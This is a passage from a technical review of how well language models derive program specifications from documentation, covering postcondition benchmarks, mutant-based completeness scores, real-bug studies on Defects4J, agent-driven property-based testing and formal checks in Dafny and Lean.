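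To see what made some assertions stronger, the researchers sorted 900 of GPT-4's partial postconditions by hand. Type checks such as `isinstance(return_val, int)` were the most common component, appearing in 47% of the postconditions. Postconditions with a type check rejected only 27% of mutants on average. Those with an arithmetic equality, such as `return_val[0] == 2 * input_val`, rejected 89%, but only 17.5% of the postconditions had one. A faulty program usually returns a wrong value of the right type, especially here, where the first line of each function states the types, while an equality permits only one value. The researchers found no significant link between the kind of check and its correctness, so equalities were not noticeably more likely to be wrong. However, GPT-4 may have chosen them mainly where the answer was easy to calculate.

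Deliberate errors were easier to catch than natural ones, which are the mistakes models make when trying to write correct code. On natural mutants alone, the mean score for partial requests fell from 0.52 to 0.40, and type checks caught only 14% of the mutants. A score that includes many deliberate errors therefore overstates how well specifications catch natural ones.

The measure of correctness was more reliable. In the hand-sorting, the researchers found that 1.1% of the postconditions were wrong but had passed the tests, all on one problem whose tests did not cover negative numbers. With the much smaller test suite of the original HumanEval, 7% of GPT-4's successes at accept@10 would have been false.

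*SpecMind* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) later achieved much higher scores on the same problems by letting a model try repeatedly. The model received the code as well as the docstring, and after each attempt it was told whether its postcondition had passed the tests and what share of the mutants it had caught. The final postconditions were correct for 99.4% of problems and caught 89.6% of mutants, about two and a half times the share caught with a single prompt. But SpecMind's stated objective is to pass the same tests and reject the same mutants that supply the feedback, so part of the gain may come from fitting them. The method also needs a trusted program, which a developer checking newly generated code does not have.

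### Functions from real projects

HumanEval+ consists of small, self-contained exercises. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) built a benchmark from 420 functions in 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java. They started with 10,000 popular projects and got 941 running with their tests. From these they took functions that had a comment of more than 15 words, some complexity, and tests that ran at least 90% of their lines. The average function is about 30 lines long.

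Zhang and Zhai made mutants in two ways. A program applied small standard changes, such as replacing a return value with `None` or altering a condition, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote individual lines to introduce a defect. They kept only mutants that failed the project's tests and didn't simply crash, which left about 24 per function.

Each function also has a reference set of postconditions, written in icontract for Python and JML for Java. GPT-5-mini drafted each set from the function, the project's code and the changes in every mutant. A draft became the reference if it accepted the original code and rejected all the mutants. Two experts revised the other drafts, about a third of the total. The references show that every function in the benchmark has a complete answer, but the benchmark doesn't use them to score models.

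The benchmark leaves out functions without such an answer, which made up 87 of the 297 Python functions and 24 of the 234 Java functions that Zhang and Zhai considered. Some of these return an iterator, a stream of values that a program can read only once, so a postcondition that reads the values uses them up. Others mainly print output or start another process, which a postcondition cannot observe. The benchmark therefore covers code that is easier to specify than typical project code.

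A set of postconditions counts as correct if the original function satisfies all of them on the project's tests. It counts as complete only if it is correct and rejects every mutant. The table gives averages over both languages and three kinds of input: the comment alone, the code alone, and the two together.

| Model | Correct | Complete | Correct at least once in five tries | Complete at least once in five tries |
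|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 26% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 21% | 82% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 9% | 40% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12% | 6% | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 4% | 20% | 6% |

GPT-5's 26% and GPT-4's mean score of 0.85 on HumanEval+ measure different things. The most comparable GPT-4 figure is the 35% of its full postconditions that rejected every mutant. Rejecting every mutant is a very strict requirement, so a specification that counts as incomplete on PostcondBench may still catch most faults. If a specification had a 95% chance of rejecting each mutant, independently of the others, it would reject all 24 only 29% of the time.

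Claude wrote correct postconditions more often than GPT-5, but only a third of its correct sets were complete, compared with just over half of GPT-5's. With Claude's specifications, a developer would have fewer failed checks to investigate, but a passed check would be weaker evidence that the code is correct.

### Why the postconditions failed

Over half the errors had nothing to do with misunderstanding the function. Zhang and Zhai examined 50 incorrect sets from GPT-5 and Claude and looked for the main cause of each failure:

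- In 54% the model had misused the contract language or its programming interface. In Java, the usual mistake involved `\old(...)`, which gives the value an expression had before the call. The models put variables inside it that did not exist until after the call.
- In 34% the model had invented a requirement. One comment promised that a function removes repeated and trailing underscores from a name, and Claude's postcondition also prohibited leading ones. Another comment warned that a function "doesn't handle signed values", by which its author meant that the function gives the sign bit no special treatment. Claude required the result never to be negative, which rules out valid results.
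- The other 12% had mismatched brackets or tried to use an empty value.

Misused syntax often causes a compilation error, so the developer can see that the specification is at fault, but an invented requirement runs normally and raises a false alarm. If the sample is typical of both models, invented requirements made roughly 18% of all GPT-5's sets and 13% of Claude's incorrect, compared with the 52% and 37% that counted as incorrect for any reason.

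Mistakes in the contract language are also fairly easy to reduce. Zhang and Zhai added a short grammar guide with examples to the prompt that included both comment and code. GPT-5's share of correct sets rose from 52% to 77%, and its share of complete sets from 30% to 40%. Claude's shares rose from 65% to 81% and from 24% to 28%, respectively. (Their comparison lists Claude's starting shares as 63% and 21%, but those are its averages over all three kinds of input.) Even with the guide, nearly two thirds of Claude's correct sets missed at least one mutant.

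Zhang and Zhai therefore looked at 50 cases in which a correct set had missed a mutant. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely. For a Python function that calculates the distance between two points, Claude's postconditions required the result to be a decimal number, at least zero, and zero exactly when the points are the same. A mutant started its sum of squares at 1 instead of 0, so the distance between different points came out too large, but those results still met all three conditions. GPT-5's postconditions caught the mutant by recalculating the distance and comparing it with the result. Endres and colleagues found the same contrast between type checks and equality checks. The missed values were often simple. Of the 50 cases, 34% involved single values such as numbers, and another 26% involved ordinary collections of them.

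A further 16% of the omissions concerned an object's state. In one example, the postconditions for a function that initializes an object checked several of its fields but not its list of points, so a mutant that initialized the list incorrectly still passed. In the remaining 6%, the postcondition crashed on the mutant's output instead of rejecting it.

Longer functions were harder. When Claude saw only the code, its sets of assertions were complete for 39% of functions under 20 lines, 21% of those with 20 to 39 lines, and 8% of those with 40 or more. Functions that rely on other parts of their project were also harder than those that need only the language's standard library. Averaged over all models and inputs, completeness in Java was 19% for project-dependent functions and 32% for standard-library ones. In Python it was 3.5% and 9%.

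These differences compound. From comments alone, GPT-5 produced a complete set for 50% of the self-contained Java functions and for under 4% of the Python functions that depend on project code. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the specification for any particular function.

### Documentation, code or both

Endres and colleagues tested the docstring with and without the code. Zhang and Zhai also tested the code without any comments. When they gave a model only the comment, they kept the rest of the file but removed the function bodies. In this table, "complete" means rejecting every mutant.

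| Model and benchmark | Result | Documentation alone | Code alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval+ (full request) | Correct | 63% | not tested | 71% |
| | Complete | 35.1% | not tested | 34.9% |
| GPT-5, PostcondBench | Correct | 43.4% | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| | Complete | 17.7% | 29.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, PostcondBench | Correct | 59.3% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
| | Complete | 15.0% | 23.4% | 23.7% |

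On HumanEval+, including the code in the prompt made no significant difference to correctness across the three models. It raised the mean completeness score by 5%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers traced the rise to assertions that reimplemented the code. The code mattered much more on PostcondBench, where GPT-5 and Claude lost more than a third of their complete sets without it. Adding the comment to a prompt that already had the code barely improved their completeness.

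One likely reason is that a HumanEval docstring describes a whole exercise, usually with examples, while a comment in a real project leaves out details that its readers can look up in the code. Both benchmarks also treat the reference code as the author's intention, and a mutant is any program that departs from it on a test. If the code rounds a result down and the comment never mentions rounding, a mutant that rounds up counts as a fault, even though the comment gives a model no reason to reject it. Some specifications judged too weak may therefore contain everything the documentation says.

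The code in both benchmarks was correct, so a model that saw it gained points by copying its behavior. These results are therefore not a good reason to show a model the code it is supposed to check. The documentation-only column is the relevant one for new code that nobody has reviewed. In that column, the best model on PostcondBench wrote a complete set less than one time in five.

### Preconditions included

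PostcondBench covers only postconditions. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on both preconditions and postconditions, written as ordinary Python functions, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar contract languages. Its easier part has 2,494 programming puzzles from the website LeetCode, and the models saw only each puzzle's description. A specification had to accept about 100 valid test cases and reject about 118 invalid ones, including wrong outputs from other models' faulty solutions.

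| Model | Puzzles: correct | Complete | Both | Project issues: correct | Complete | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82% | 60% | 47% | 20% | 46% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 53% | 46% | 31% | 53% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 46% | 41% | 37% | 57% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 52% | 40% | 19% | 59% | 9% |

A specification that rejected everything would count as "complete" here, because completeness does not require correctness. On the puzzles, most of these four models' failures were specifications that were correct but too weak. The pattern reversed on the harder part of the benchmark, which consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, given with the relevant code. Even the best model wrote a correct specification for only 37% of them. Many specifications failed because they did not refer properly to other parts of the project, and others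 were too restrictive. A specification that crashes will usually fail on both good and bad code, which probably accounts for some of the "complete" results.

Chen and colleagues conclude that writing specifications is much harder for models than writing code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of the same 500 issues but specified only about 20% of them correctly and completely. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 77% comes from the developer's own report and was obtained under different conditions, and a specification has to handle wrong behavior as well as right. The gap is still large enough to cast doubt on the assumption that a model that can write a function can also describe it precisely.

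Even poor specifications helped somewhat in selecting code. In another experiment, for each puzzle, Qwen3-32B wrote ten solutions, a specification and five test inputs, and Chen and colleagues ranked the solutions by how many of the resulting checks they passed. The top-ranked solution was correct 73.9% of the time, compared with 71.2% for a random choice. The gain was small, but the model rarely wrote a fully correct specification.

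GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models. The scores are therefore a better guide to which functions are hard to specify than to how well the best current model would do.

### How much depends on the tests and mutants

All these scores assume that the tests cover the inputs that matter. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, measured how often that assumption fails. They adapted 40 HumanEval problems so that models could not have seen them in training, and wrote tests by hand that exercised every branch of each program. To pass, a model's answer had to agree with their reference specification on every test. They then automatically generated about 1,660 more postcondition tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of their 24 models, but 9.6% of its postconditions that had passed the handwritten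 tests failed the new ones. PostcondBench relies on the projects' own tests, around 27 per function in Python and 40 in Java, so some of the sets it counts as correct are probably wrong too.

A test failure can also come from a problem in the benchmark. One of the 40 problems asks for text to be encoded so that a run of spaces becomes a dash. An automatically generated test used a vertical tab, a rare character that Python programs often treat as white space. Some of Claude's postconditions required a dash there and failed, because the reference specification leaves the character unchanged. Prasetya and colleagues concede that the description was arguably ambiguous. As with "remove duplicates", the benchmark counts one of two defensible readings as an error.

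The choice of mutants affects completeness in a similar way. When Zhang and Zhai used a random tenth of their mutants, GPT-5's share of complete sets was 33% instead of 26%. Leaving out the mutants written by GPT-4o-mini raised Claude's share from 21% to 29%. Dropping any one type of standard change made little difference, and the scores had almost leveled off with 80% of the mutants, so the results are stable for this pool of mutants, though a different pool could give different results. Zhang and Zhai used mutants because project histories usually contain only one faulty version of a function, too few to measure completeness. They cite earlier software-testing research that found a link between mutants and real faults, but they did not test whether the link holds for specifications.

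Some mutants behave just like the original code and so are not faults. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined an older mutant score on a Java function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. An exact postcondition scored only 0.94 because two of the 33 mutants were of this kind. An empty postcondition scored 0.09 because the score counts every failed proof as a caught mutant, and the verifier could not prove that some of the altered code was safe. Endres and colleagues, like Zhang and Zhai, avoid both problems by running the code and keeping only mutants that fail a test. However, their scores omit any fault that no test reveals, such as the first two mutants in the remove-duplicates example when the test with a repeated number was missing.

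Misu and colleagues also compared their automatic score with human judgment. To compute the score, they alter the outputs instead of the code, for example by adding 1 to a number, and check whether the postcondition rejects the altered outputs. Two doctoral students with seven years of Java experience rated 100 specifications without seeing the scores. The researchers classed a specification as adequate if it accepted at least 75% of valid outputs and rejected at least 75% of altered ones. This classification matched the students' verdict for 67 of the 100 specifications.

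## Derived specifications tried on real bugs

Mutants are artificial, and a specification that rejects them may still miss the mistakes that programmers actually make. Several groups have therefore tried derived specifications on past bugs in real software. More recent studies have searched current software for unreported bugs.

### Faulty and fixed versions

The usual source of historical bugs is Defects4J, a collection of 835 bugs from 17 Java projects. For each bug it contains the faulty code, the developers' fixed code, tests that expose the bug, and other tests from the project. The two versions differ only in the changes that fix the bug.

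Endres and colleagues inserted each derived postcondition into the faulty and fixed versions of the code and ran the tests. A postcondition counted as catching the bug if it held on every test in the fixed version and failed on at least one in the faulty version.

This procedure treats the developers' fix as a record of what they intended. If the fix departs from the Javadoc, a postcondition that follows the Javadoc counts as wrong. The procedure also supplies an input that exposes the bug. A developer who doesn't know about the bug may never run the function on an input that makes the postcondition fail.

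The study covered the 525 bugs that the researchers could reproduce with Java 8. The fixes for these bugs changed 840 functions. For each function, GPT-4 and the open-source model StarChat each wrote ten postconditions from the comments alone and ten more from the comments and the faulty code. In every request, the researchers used the simple prompt to ask for a postcondition covering only one aspect of the function's behavior.

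| Model | Shown | Compiled | Held on fixed code | At least one of ten held | Bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | comments | 65% | 32% | 66% | 35 |
| GPT-4 | comments and faulty code | 73% | 39% | 75% | 47 |
| StarChat | comments | 25% | 11% | 55% | 19 |
| StarChat | comments and faulty code | 29% | 12% | 56% | 24 |

The 33,600 postconditions from both models and both kinds of prompt caught 64 of the bugs, or 12%. The best single setting caught 9%, counting a bug as caught if any of the ten postconditions for a function caught it.

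GPT-4 caught more bugs when it was given the faulty code, which is surprising because a model may copy faults from the code into the specification. Endres and colleagues suggest that many comments were incomplete and that the code helped the model deal with complicated objects. The model may still have copied faults in some functions.

### A rule from the Javadoc

One of the 64 bugs was in Commons CLI, a library for command-line programs. Its function `renderWrappedText` breaks long text into lines and indents every line after the first. The Javadoc describes the parameter `width` as "The number of characters to display per line". In the faulty version, the indented lines could exceed that width by the size of the indentation. With a width of 40 and an indentation of 8, a line could have 48 characters.

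From the comments alone, GPT-4 wrote this postcondition, in which `rVal` is the returned text:

```java
assert rVal.toString().lines().allMatch(line -> line.length() <= width);
```

The assertion splits the text into lines and requires each to have at most `width` characters, so it fails on a line of 48 characters. It is a weak specification, since it would accept an empty text or one with half the words missing. But it caught the bug because it covers the one rule that the code broke.

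Another bug took some mathematical knowledge to catch. A function in Commons Math is documented as returning "a new line with reversed direction", but the faulty version kept only about ten digits of the direction. The documentation comment doesn't mention precision. GPT-4's specification required the new direction to be the exact negative of the old one, and the rounded result failed that check.

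### TOGA and Daikon

Endres and colleagues compared their results with those of two older tools. TOGA is a neural network that completes tests. A test generator called EvoSuite first writes a sequence of calls, and TOGA then predicts what should follow, either a condition on the result or an exception. TOGA had caught 42 of the bugs in the study's selection. TOGA and the postconditions together caught 101 bugs. Only 5 of these were caught by both, while TOGA alone caught 37 and the postconditions alone caught 59.

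The overlap is small because the two methods ran on different tests and could detect different kinds of failure. For 52 of the 64 bugs that the postconditions caught, EvoSuite never generated a test that reached the faulty code, so TOGA could not catch them. The postconditions ran on the developers' own tests, which did reach that code, so part of their advantage came from better tests rather than better specifications. Most of the bugs that TOGA caught involved exceptions. In Commons Compress, for example, the faulty code treated certain small files as tar archives, and the fixed code throws an exception instead. The derived postconditions described only what a function returns, so they could not express this requirement.

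Daikon, which infers conditions from a program's runs, did much worse. The researchers ran it on the faulty versions of the same 101 bugs, using only tests that did not expose the bug. It produced postconditions for 78 of the bugs, but only three postconditions distinguished the faulty version from the fixed one, and two of those were wrong.

One of Daikon's wrong specifications concerned a Commons Math function that calculates a starting point for a numerical search. The faulty version returned d/(d − 2) for every d, although the result must never be negative. Daikon was given only results close to 1 and 1.5, so its specification allowed no others, but the fixed version returns many other values. GPT-4 wrote `returnValue >= 0`, which is correct and catches the bug at d = 1, where the faulty result is −1. It misses the bug at d = 2 because dividing a positive decimal number by zero in Java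 gives infinity, which passes the check.

### Expecto on the same collection

Lee and Heo tested Expecto, their system for building a specification from an outline, on 501 functions from 336 Defects4J bugs. They chose bugs that show up as failed assertions, which leaves out many of the exceptions that postconditions had missed. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, received the Javadoc and the source code.

| Outcome | Expecto | Base prompt | Simple prompt |
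|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct runs and caught the bug | 42 | 6 | 14 |
| Accepted correct runs but missed the bug | 401 | 224 | 220 |
| Rejected correct runs and also failed on the bug | 24 | 53 | 95 |
| Neither accepted correct runs nor caught the bug | 34 | 218 | 172 |

Expecto's specifications accepted all correct runs for 443 functions, nearly twice as many as with either prompt, but for 401 of those functions they also accepted the faulty code. Every function in this set was involved in a real bug, and 80% of them passed. A pass from Expecto was therefore very weak evidence that a function had no bugs.

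Direct prompting looks much worse here than in the original study, with the simple prompt catching bugs in 14 functions instead of 70. This is probably mainly because Endres and colleagues gave credit if any of 40 postconditions for a function caught the bug, while Lee and Heo counted one outcome per function. The two studies also used different models and different selections of bugs. Individual postconditions were no less accurate than before, as 47% of those from the simple prompt accepted all correct runs, compared with 39% in GPT-4's best setting in the original study. The lower catch rate is more realistic for a developer who makes a single request.

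Lee and Heo describe a function that counts the ways to choose k items from n. The faulty version returned wrong results for large n. The simple prompt produced only `returnValue >= 1`, which missed the bug. Expecto's specification caught it by comparing the result with the standard formula. According to the Javadoc, 66 is the largest n for which all results fit into Java's 64-bit numbers, and Expecto's specification requires the function to return nothing for any larger n. This is a misreading, because some results for larger n do fit. For example, there are 67 ways to choose one item from 67, but the printed specification would reject that answer.

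Training a model for the task hasn't raised the catch rate much. Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Breaking the Myth*, trained a small 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,500 examples. On Defects4J, its postconditions held on the fixed code for 43% of functions and caught about 11% of bugs, roughly as many as GPT-4o's. They describe a function that puts a tooltip into a web page, where characters such as "<" must appear in coded form. Direct prompting produced a postcondition requiring the output to contain the original text. If that text includes "<", the postcondition accepts the dangerous raw text and rejects the properly coded version.

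### How many alarms are real

In GPT-4's best setting, 73% of single postconditions compiled. Of all the postconditions, 39% held on the fixed code and 34% compiled but failed on it. So 47% (34/73) of the postconditions a developer could run would raise a false alarm if the tests were thorough enough.

How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on how many functions have bugs. Let w be the share of usable postconditions that are wrong, p the share of functions with a bug, and d the chance that a correct postcondition catches a bug that is there. Suppose that a wrong postcondition fails whether or not the code is faulty, and count an alarm as real only if a correct postcondition raised it. Then:

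share of alarms that are real = (1 − w)pd / ((1 − w)pd + w)

Here w is 0.47. A value of 0.1 for d is slightly generous, because in Lee and Heo's experiment 6% of the correct postconditions from the simple prompt caught the bug, and 9% of Expecto's did. The values of p in the table are illustrative. The last column assumes a filter that removes 95% of the false alarms and mistakenly removes a fifth of the real ones.

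| Functions with a bug | Real alarms per 1,000 functions | False alarms | Share real | Share real after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 466 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10% | 5 | 466 | 1% | 16% |
| 50% | 27 | 466 | 5% | 48% |

In a mature library where one function in a hundred has a bug, almost every alarm would be false, and even a good filter would not make the alarms worth reading. An alarm is more likely to be real in new code that often contains bugs. Better specifications also make real alarms a larger share of the total. If 10% of functions had bugs, about 7% of unfiltered alarms would be real at Expecto's rates (58 of 501 specifications wrong, 42 catching the bug), compared with 1% at GPT-4's.

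Preconditions can prevent some of these false alarms. *Tratto* gives an example from a charting library, where a comment describes a parameter as "the series index (zero based)". The precondition `series >= 0` keeps a test generator from trying −1. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), a paper on deriving whole contracts from natural language, finds preconditions equally important when a verifier checks the code.

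The Tratto tool also builds each assertion one symbol at a time and restricts its model to symbols that keep the assertion valid Java. In its developers' comparison, 72% of Tratto's assertions were correct, compared with 24% of GPT-4's. Nearly half of GPT-4's assertions did not compile. But Tratto produced only 52% of the expected assertions, while GPT-4 produced 89%.

### Searching for unreported bugs

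Outside a benchmark, someone has to find the input that exposes a bug. *Property-based testing* does this by generating many inputs, usually at random, and checking a general property on each. In Python, programmers typically use a library called Hypothesis. A test for the remove-duplicates function could look like this:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_occurs_once(numbers):
    result = remove_duplicates(numbers)
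    assert all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in result)
```

The `@given` line makes Hypothesis generate lists of whole numbers. It serves as a precondition, and the assertion is the postcondition from the earlier example. With the `dict.fromkeys` version of the function, Hypothesis soon generates a list with a repeat, and the test fails. Hypothesis then looks for a simpler list that still fails, such as [0,0]. A property can also link several functions. For example, decoding an encoded text should give back the original.

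In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 write property-based tests for 100 Python packages. The agent read the documentation and the code, and was told to test only properties with explicit support in the code's docstrings, its comments or the way other code uses it. It ran its tests, examined every failure and revised any test it judged mistaken. It then reported each failure it still considered a bug, producing 984 reports.

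A model scored the reports, and two of the researchers reviewed 50 drawn at random from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the package's maintainers. Because the sample was small, the margin of error is wide, from 42% to 70% for valid bugs. The reviewers often disagreed before settling on a verdict, so even experienced programmers found it hard to say what the code was supposed to do.

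With a stricter scoring scheme, 18 of the 21 top-ranked reports (86%) were valid, but the scheme discarded many other valid reports. If 56% of the reports in the sampled pool were valid, that pool contained about 440 valid bugs.

The researchers sent five bugs to maintainers, who accepted fixes for three. One of the three was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did. A fourth was a false alarm. The agent had tested a property that seems beyond dispute, that a function for calculating the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. For the older Julian calendar it sometimes did not, and the maintainers replied that this was intended because the Julian and Gregorian calendars differ.

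Reliable filtering can take a lot of human work. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a second round of review in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*. Three experts reviewed each high-priority bug, for an average of one hour per bug, and the researchers dropped the bug if any of the three was unsure.

### From Python packages to compilers and databases

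In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs. These included the compilers GCC and Clang, the database PostgreSQL and the machine-learning library PyTorch. The property came from documentation for 78% of the tests and from code for 14%.

One test concerned cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. According to the manual, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day, starting with Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules and compared its predictions with the output of a cronie command that lists upcoming jobs. The command listed a job at midnight on a Monday, which the rules exclude.

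The researchers examined 30 of the 627 distinct failures from one round of testing, and 9 (30%) were real. For an older method that gives the model only the documentation and never runs the tests, 4 of 30 were real.

In a separate bug hunt with the same agent, another AI agent discarded likely false alarms. The researchers then read and reproduced each remaining candidate before reporting it. They sent 180 reports to developers, who confirmed 109, rejected 3 and had not yet answered 68. Developers therefore confirmed 97% of the reports they ruled on. The 30% and the 97% come from different runs, and developers may be slower to answer doubtful reports, but the gap suggests that careful filtering can make alarms reliable. Only 24 of the 180 reports were about crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The rest were about wrong results, which a test can detect only if it checks for some property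 of the right answer.

These searches cannot measure how many bugs the agent missed, because nobody knows how many there are. To measure this, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries for *PBT-Bench* and gave agents the documentation as their only guide to correct behavior. When told to write property-based tests, the agents found 42% to 83% of the bugs, depending on the model.

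These rates are far above the roughly 10% on Defects4J, but the tasks differ. Jing and colleagues chose only bugs that break a documented rule and that a property-based test can expose, and the agents could run and revise their tests. In a sample of the misses, 31% came from tests that discarded the inputs that trigger the bug, and another 31% came from generators whose range was too narrow. Both mistakes have the same effect as an overly strict precondition.

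### Old bugs and generated code

Defects4J is public. Endres and colleagues confirm that StarChat's training data included it and say that GPT-4's may have too. They consider the risk from this overlap limited because the collection contains no postconditions to memorize. But a model that had memorized the fixed code or the discussion of a bug could write a postcondition to match.

Naziri and colleagues took more precautions. Their agent could not access the web or a program's history, and they counted a previously reported bug only if its first public report came after the training cutoff of the model that found it. Of their 109 confirmed bugs, 44 duplicated such reports and 65 were new, so memory of earlier reports cannot explain the results.

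Defects4J also consists of mistakes made by people, and a model's mistakes may be different. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. The requirements are much longer than a docstring, but they too describe in ordinary language what the code should do. One testing agent derived properties from the requirements before it looked at the code, and another derived them from the code alone. Both ran on Claude Opus 5.

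| | Requirements first | Code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Failing tests | 204 | 193 |
| Failing tests that a reviewer linked to a bug | 193 | 186 |
| Bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Bugs that the other agent missed | 56 | 43 |

Together the agents found 169 bugs, but both agents found only 70 of them (41%). The overlap was 84% on the planted bugs in PBT-Bench, where both agents had the documentation. In the generated applications, most of the bugs that only the requirements-first agent found were errors of logic or state, such as incorrect calculations and outdated data. If the code contains such an error consistently, a test derived from that code will repeat the error and pass. The agent that worked from the code alone was better at finding inputs that the program failed to handle, such as malformed or oversized values.

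Claude Opus 5 also served as the reviewer, and it judged that about 95% of the first agent's failing tests pointed to a bug. The applications came with no list of known bugs to check its judgments against. If the reviewer misread a requirement in the same way as the testing agent, it would have counted a false alarm as a bug. The researchers checked a sample of 25 bugs by hand.

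## Formal specifications tried on concrete cases

A test can run a Python assertion because it is ordinary code, but specifications for a verifier or a proof assistant are logical statements that a computer often cannot run. Researchers have to look for a proof to find out whether such a specification accepts a particular output. This makes the quality of the specifications harder to measure, because the search can fail even when the specification is correct.

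### Why some specifications cannot be run

The main obstacle is the quantifier, a phrase such as "for every x" or "there is an x". Python's `all(x in b for x in result)` goes through a finite list, but a quantifier in Dafny can range over every integer, and no program can try them all. Sometimes a tool can work out that only a few values matter, but often it can't. Dafny specifications may also mention *ghost* variables, which exist only for the proof, not in the running program.

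Recursive definitions cause a different difficulty. Rocq can compute recursive functions, but it also has *inductive predicates*, which are sets of rules about when something holds. Its standard definition of a permutation is an inductive predicate. Someone can use the rules to prove that [2,1] is a permutation of [1,2], but the rules don't provide a procedure for determining whether one list is a permutation of another.

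A prover can still settle a single case by reasoning about it. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, calls this symbolic testing. For a test with input i and correct output o, his tool keeps the function's specification and replaces its body with lines that fix the input to i and return o. It then asks Dafny to prove the postcondition:

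{true} x := i; y := o {post(x, y)}

This notation means that once x has the value i and y has the value o, the postcondition holds. The specification counts as correct if Dafny can prove this for every test. To measure completeness, the tool changes each output in up to five ways, for example by dropping an element from a list or adding a random amount to a number:

completeness = (altered outputs for which the proof fails) / (all altered outputs)

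Endres and colleagues needed a trusted program and a set of mutants for their completeness score. This one needs only the tests.

### The common-elements example

Lahiri tried the method on a collection of 153 Dafny programs with specifications, many of them written by GPT-4. The researchers who built the collection had read the specifications and labeled each one wrong, weak or strong. One task is to find the elements that two arrays share, and GPT-4 wrote two postconditions for it. In simplified notation they are:

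```
for every x:  x in result ==> (x in a and x in b)
no number occurs twice in result
```

The first line requires every element of the result to occur in both arrays. The specification had the label "strong", and it does read like a full description. But the arrow `==>` points only one way. Nothing requires the shared elements to appear in the result. The repair is to replace the arrow in the first line with `<==>`, so that a number is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays. For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the two versions compare as follows:

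| Output | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [4,5] (expected) | accepts | accepts |
| [5,4] | accepts | accepts |
| [4] | accepts | rejects |
| [] | accepts | rejects |
| [6] | rejects | rejects |
| [4,4,5] | rejects | rejects |

A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the original specification on any pair of arrays. The tool detected this gap when it dropped an element from the expected result and the proof still succeeded. It gave the specification a completeness score of 0.6.

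Two more "strong" specifications had similar gaps. The one for removing the elements of one array from another used the same one-way implication. The one for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list required only that no difference exceed the result, so it would usually accept a billion. For three other tasks, the tests were wrong because of errors in copying them from Python. For example, they gave the cube of 5 as 25, and the specifications correctly rejected such values.

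Otherwise the scores mostly agreed with the labels. The tool also detected an error the experts had already found, in which GPT-4 made the common mistake of reading "remove duplicates" as an instruction to keep one copy of each value.

Lahiri could check only 64 of the 153 specifications. Many of the others failed because his script could not read the Dafny files properly, which is easy to fix. Other failures came from the prover. Dafny unrolls a recursive definition only a limited number of times, which is enough for most general proofs, but counting the true values in a particular array takes one unrolling per element. Quantifiers can cause just as much trouble. To confirm that 97 is prime, the prover has to consider every possible divisor up to 96, and it may not do so. Even the common-elements check needed extra lines that listed the arrays' elements one by one.

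The completeness score also treats a failed proof as a rejection, although the prover can fail to prove a true statement. Lahiri argues that this is reasonable because the tool computes the score only after Dafny has proved the correct outputs. The altered task differs in a single value, so he conjectures that Dafny should be able to prove it by the same reasoning if the statement is true.

### Proofs and tests in VERINA

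Ye and colleagues set a higher standard in VERINA. Each of its Lean tasks has a reference specification, and the evaluation first asks a language model to prove that a derived specification agrees with the reference on all inputs and outputs. If the model finds no proof, the evaluation uses concrete tests instead. The last three columns of this table give the share of specifications that each method recognized as both correct and complete.

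| Specifications by | Proofs by o4-mini | Proofs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.7% | 1.6% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.7% | 2.6% | 41.6% |

Every specification that passed by proof also passed the tests. To see which method was right when they differed, Ye and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen specifications that had passed the tests but had not been proved, and all 20 were good. The sample is small, so if 14% of such specifications were faulty, a sample of 20 would still contain no faulty ones about one time in twenty. Even so, the low proof rates are due much more to the provers' limits than to bad specifications.

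Using tests avoids most of the proving, because the reference specification's result on each test is already known and the evaluation only has to check whether the derived specification gives the same result. Once the values are fixed, Lean has a built-in procedure that can compute whether many statements are true. For the others, the evaluation looks for a counterexample by trying up to 1,000 random values for the remaining variables. About 7% of o4-mini's specifications were still undecided after this, and another 24% did not compile. Trying more random values would not have helped, since the undecided share was almost the same with 100 values and with 2,000.

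A typical task has only 5 tests with correct outputs and 12 with incorrect outputs or invalid inputs. A specification that passes them may still be wrong for an input the tests don't cover, and only a proof could rule that out.

### What the COINS score measures

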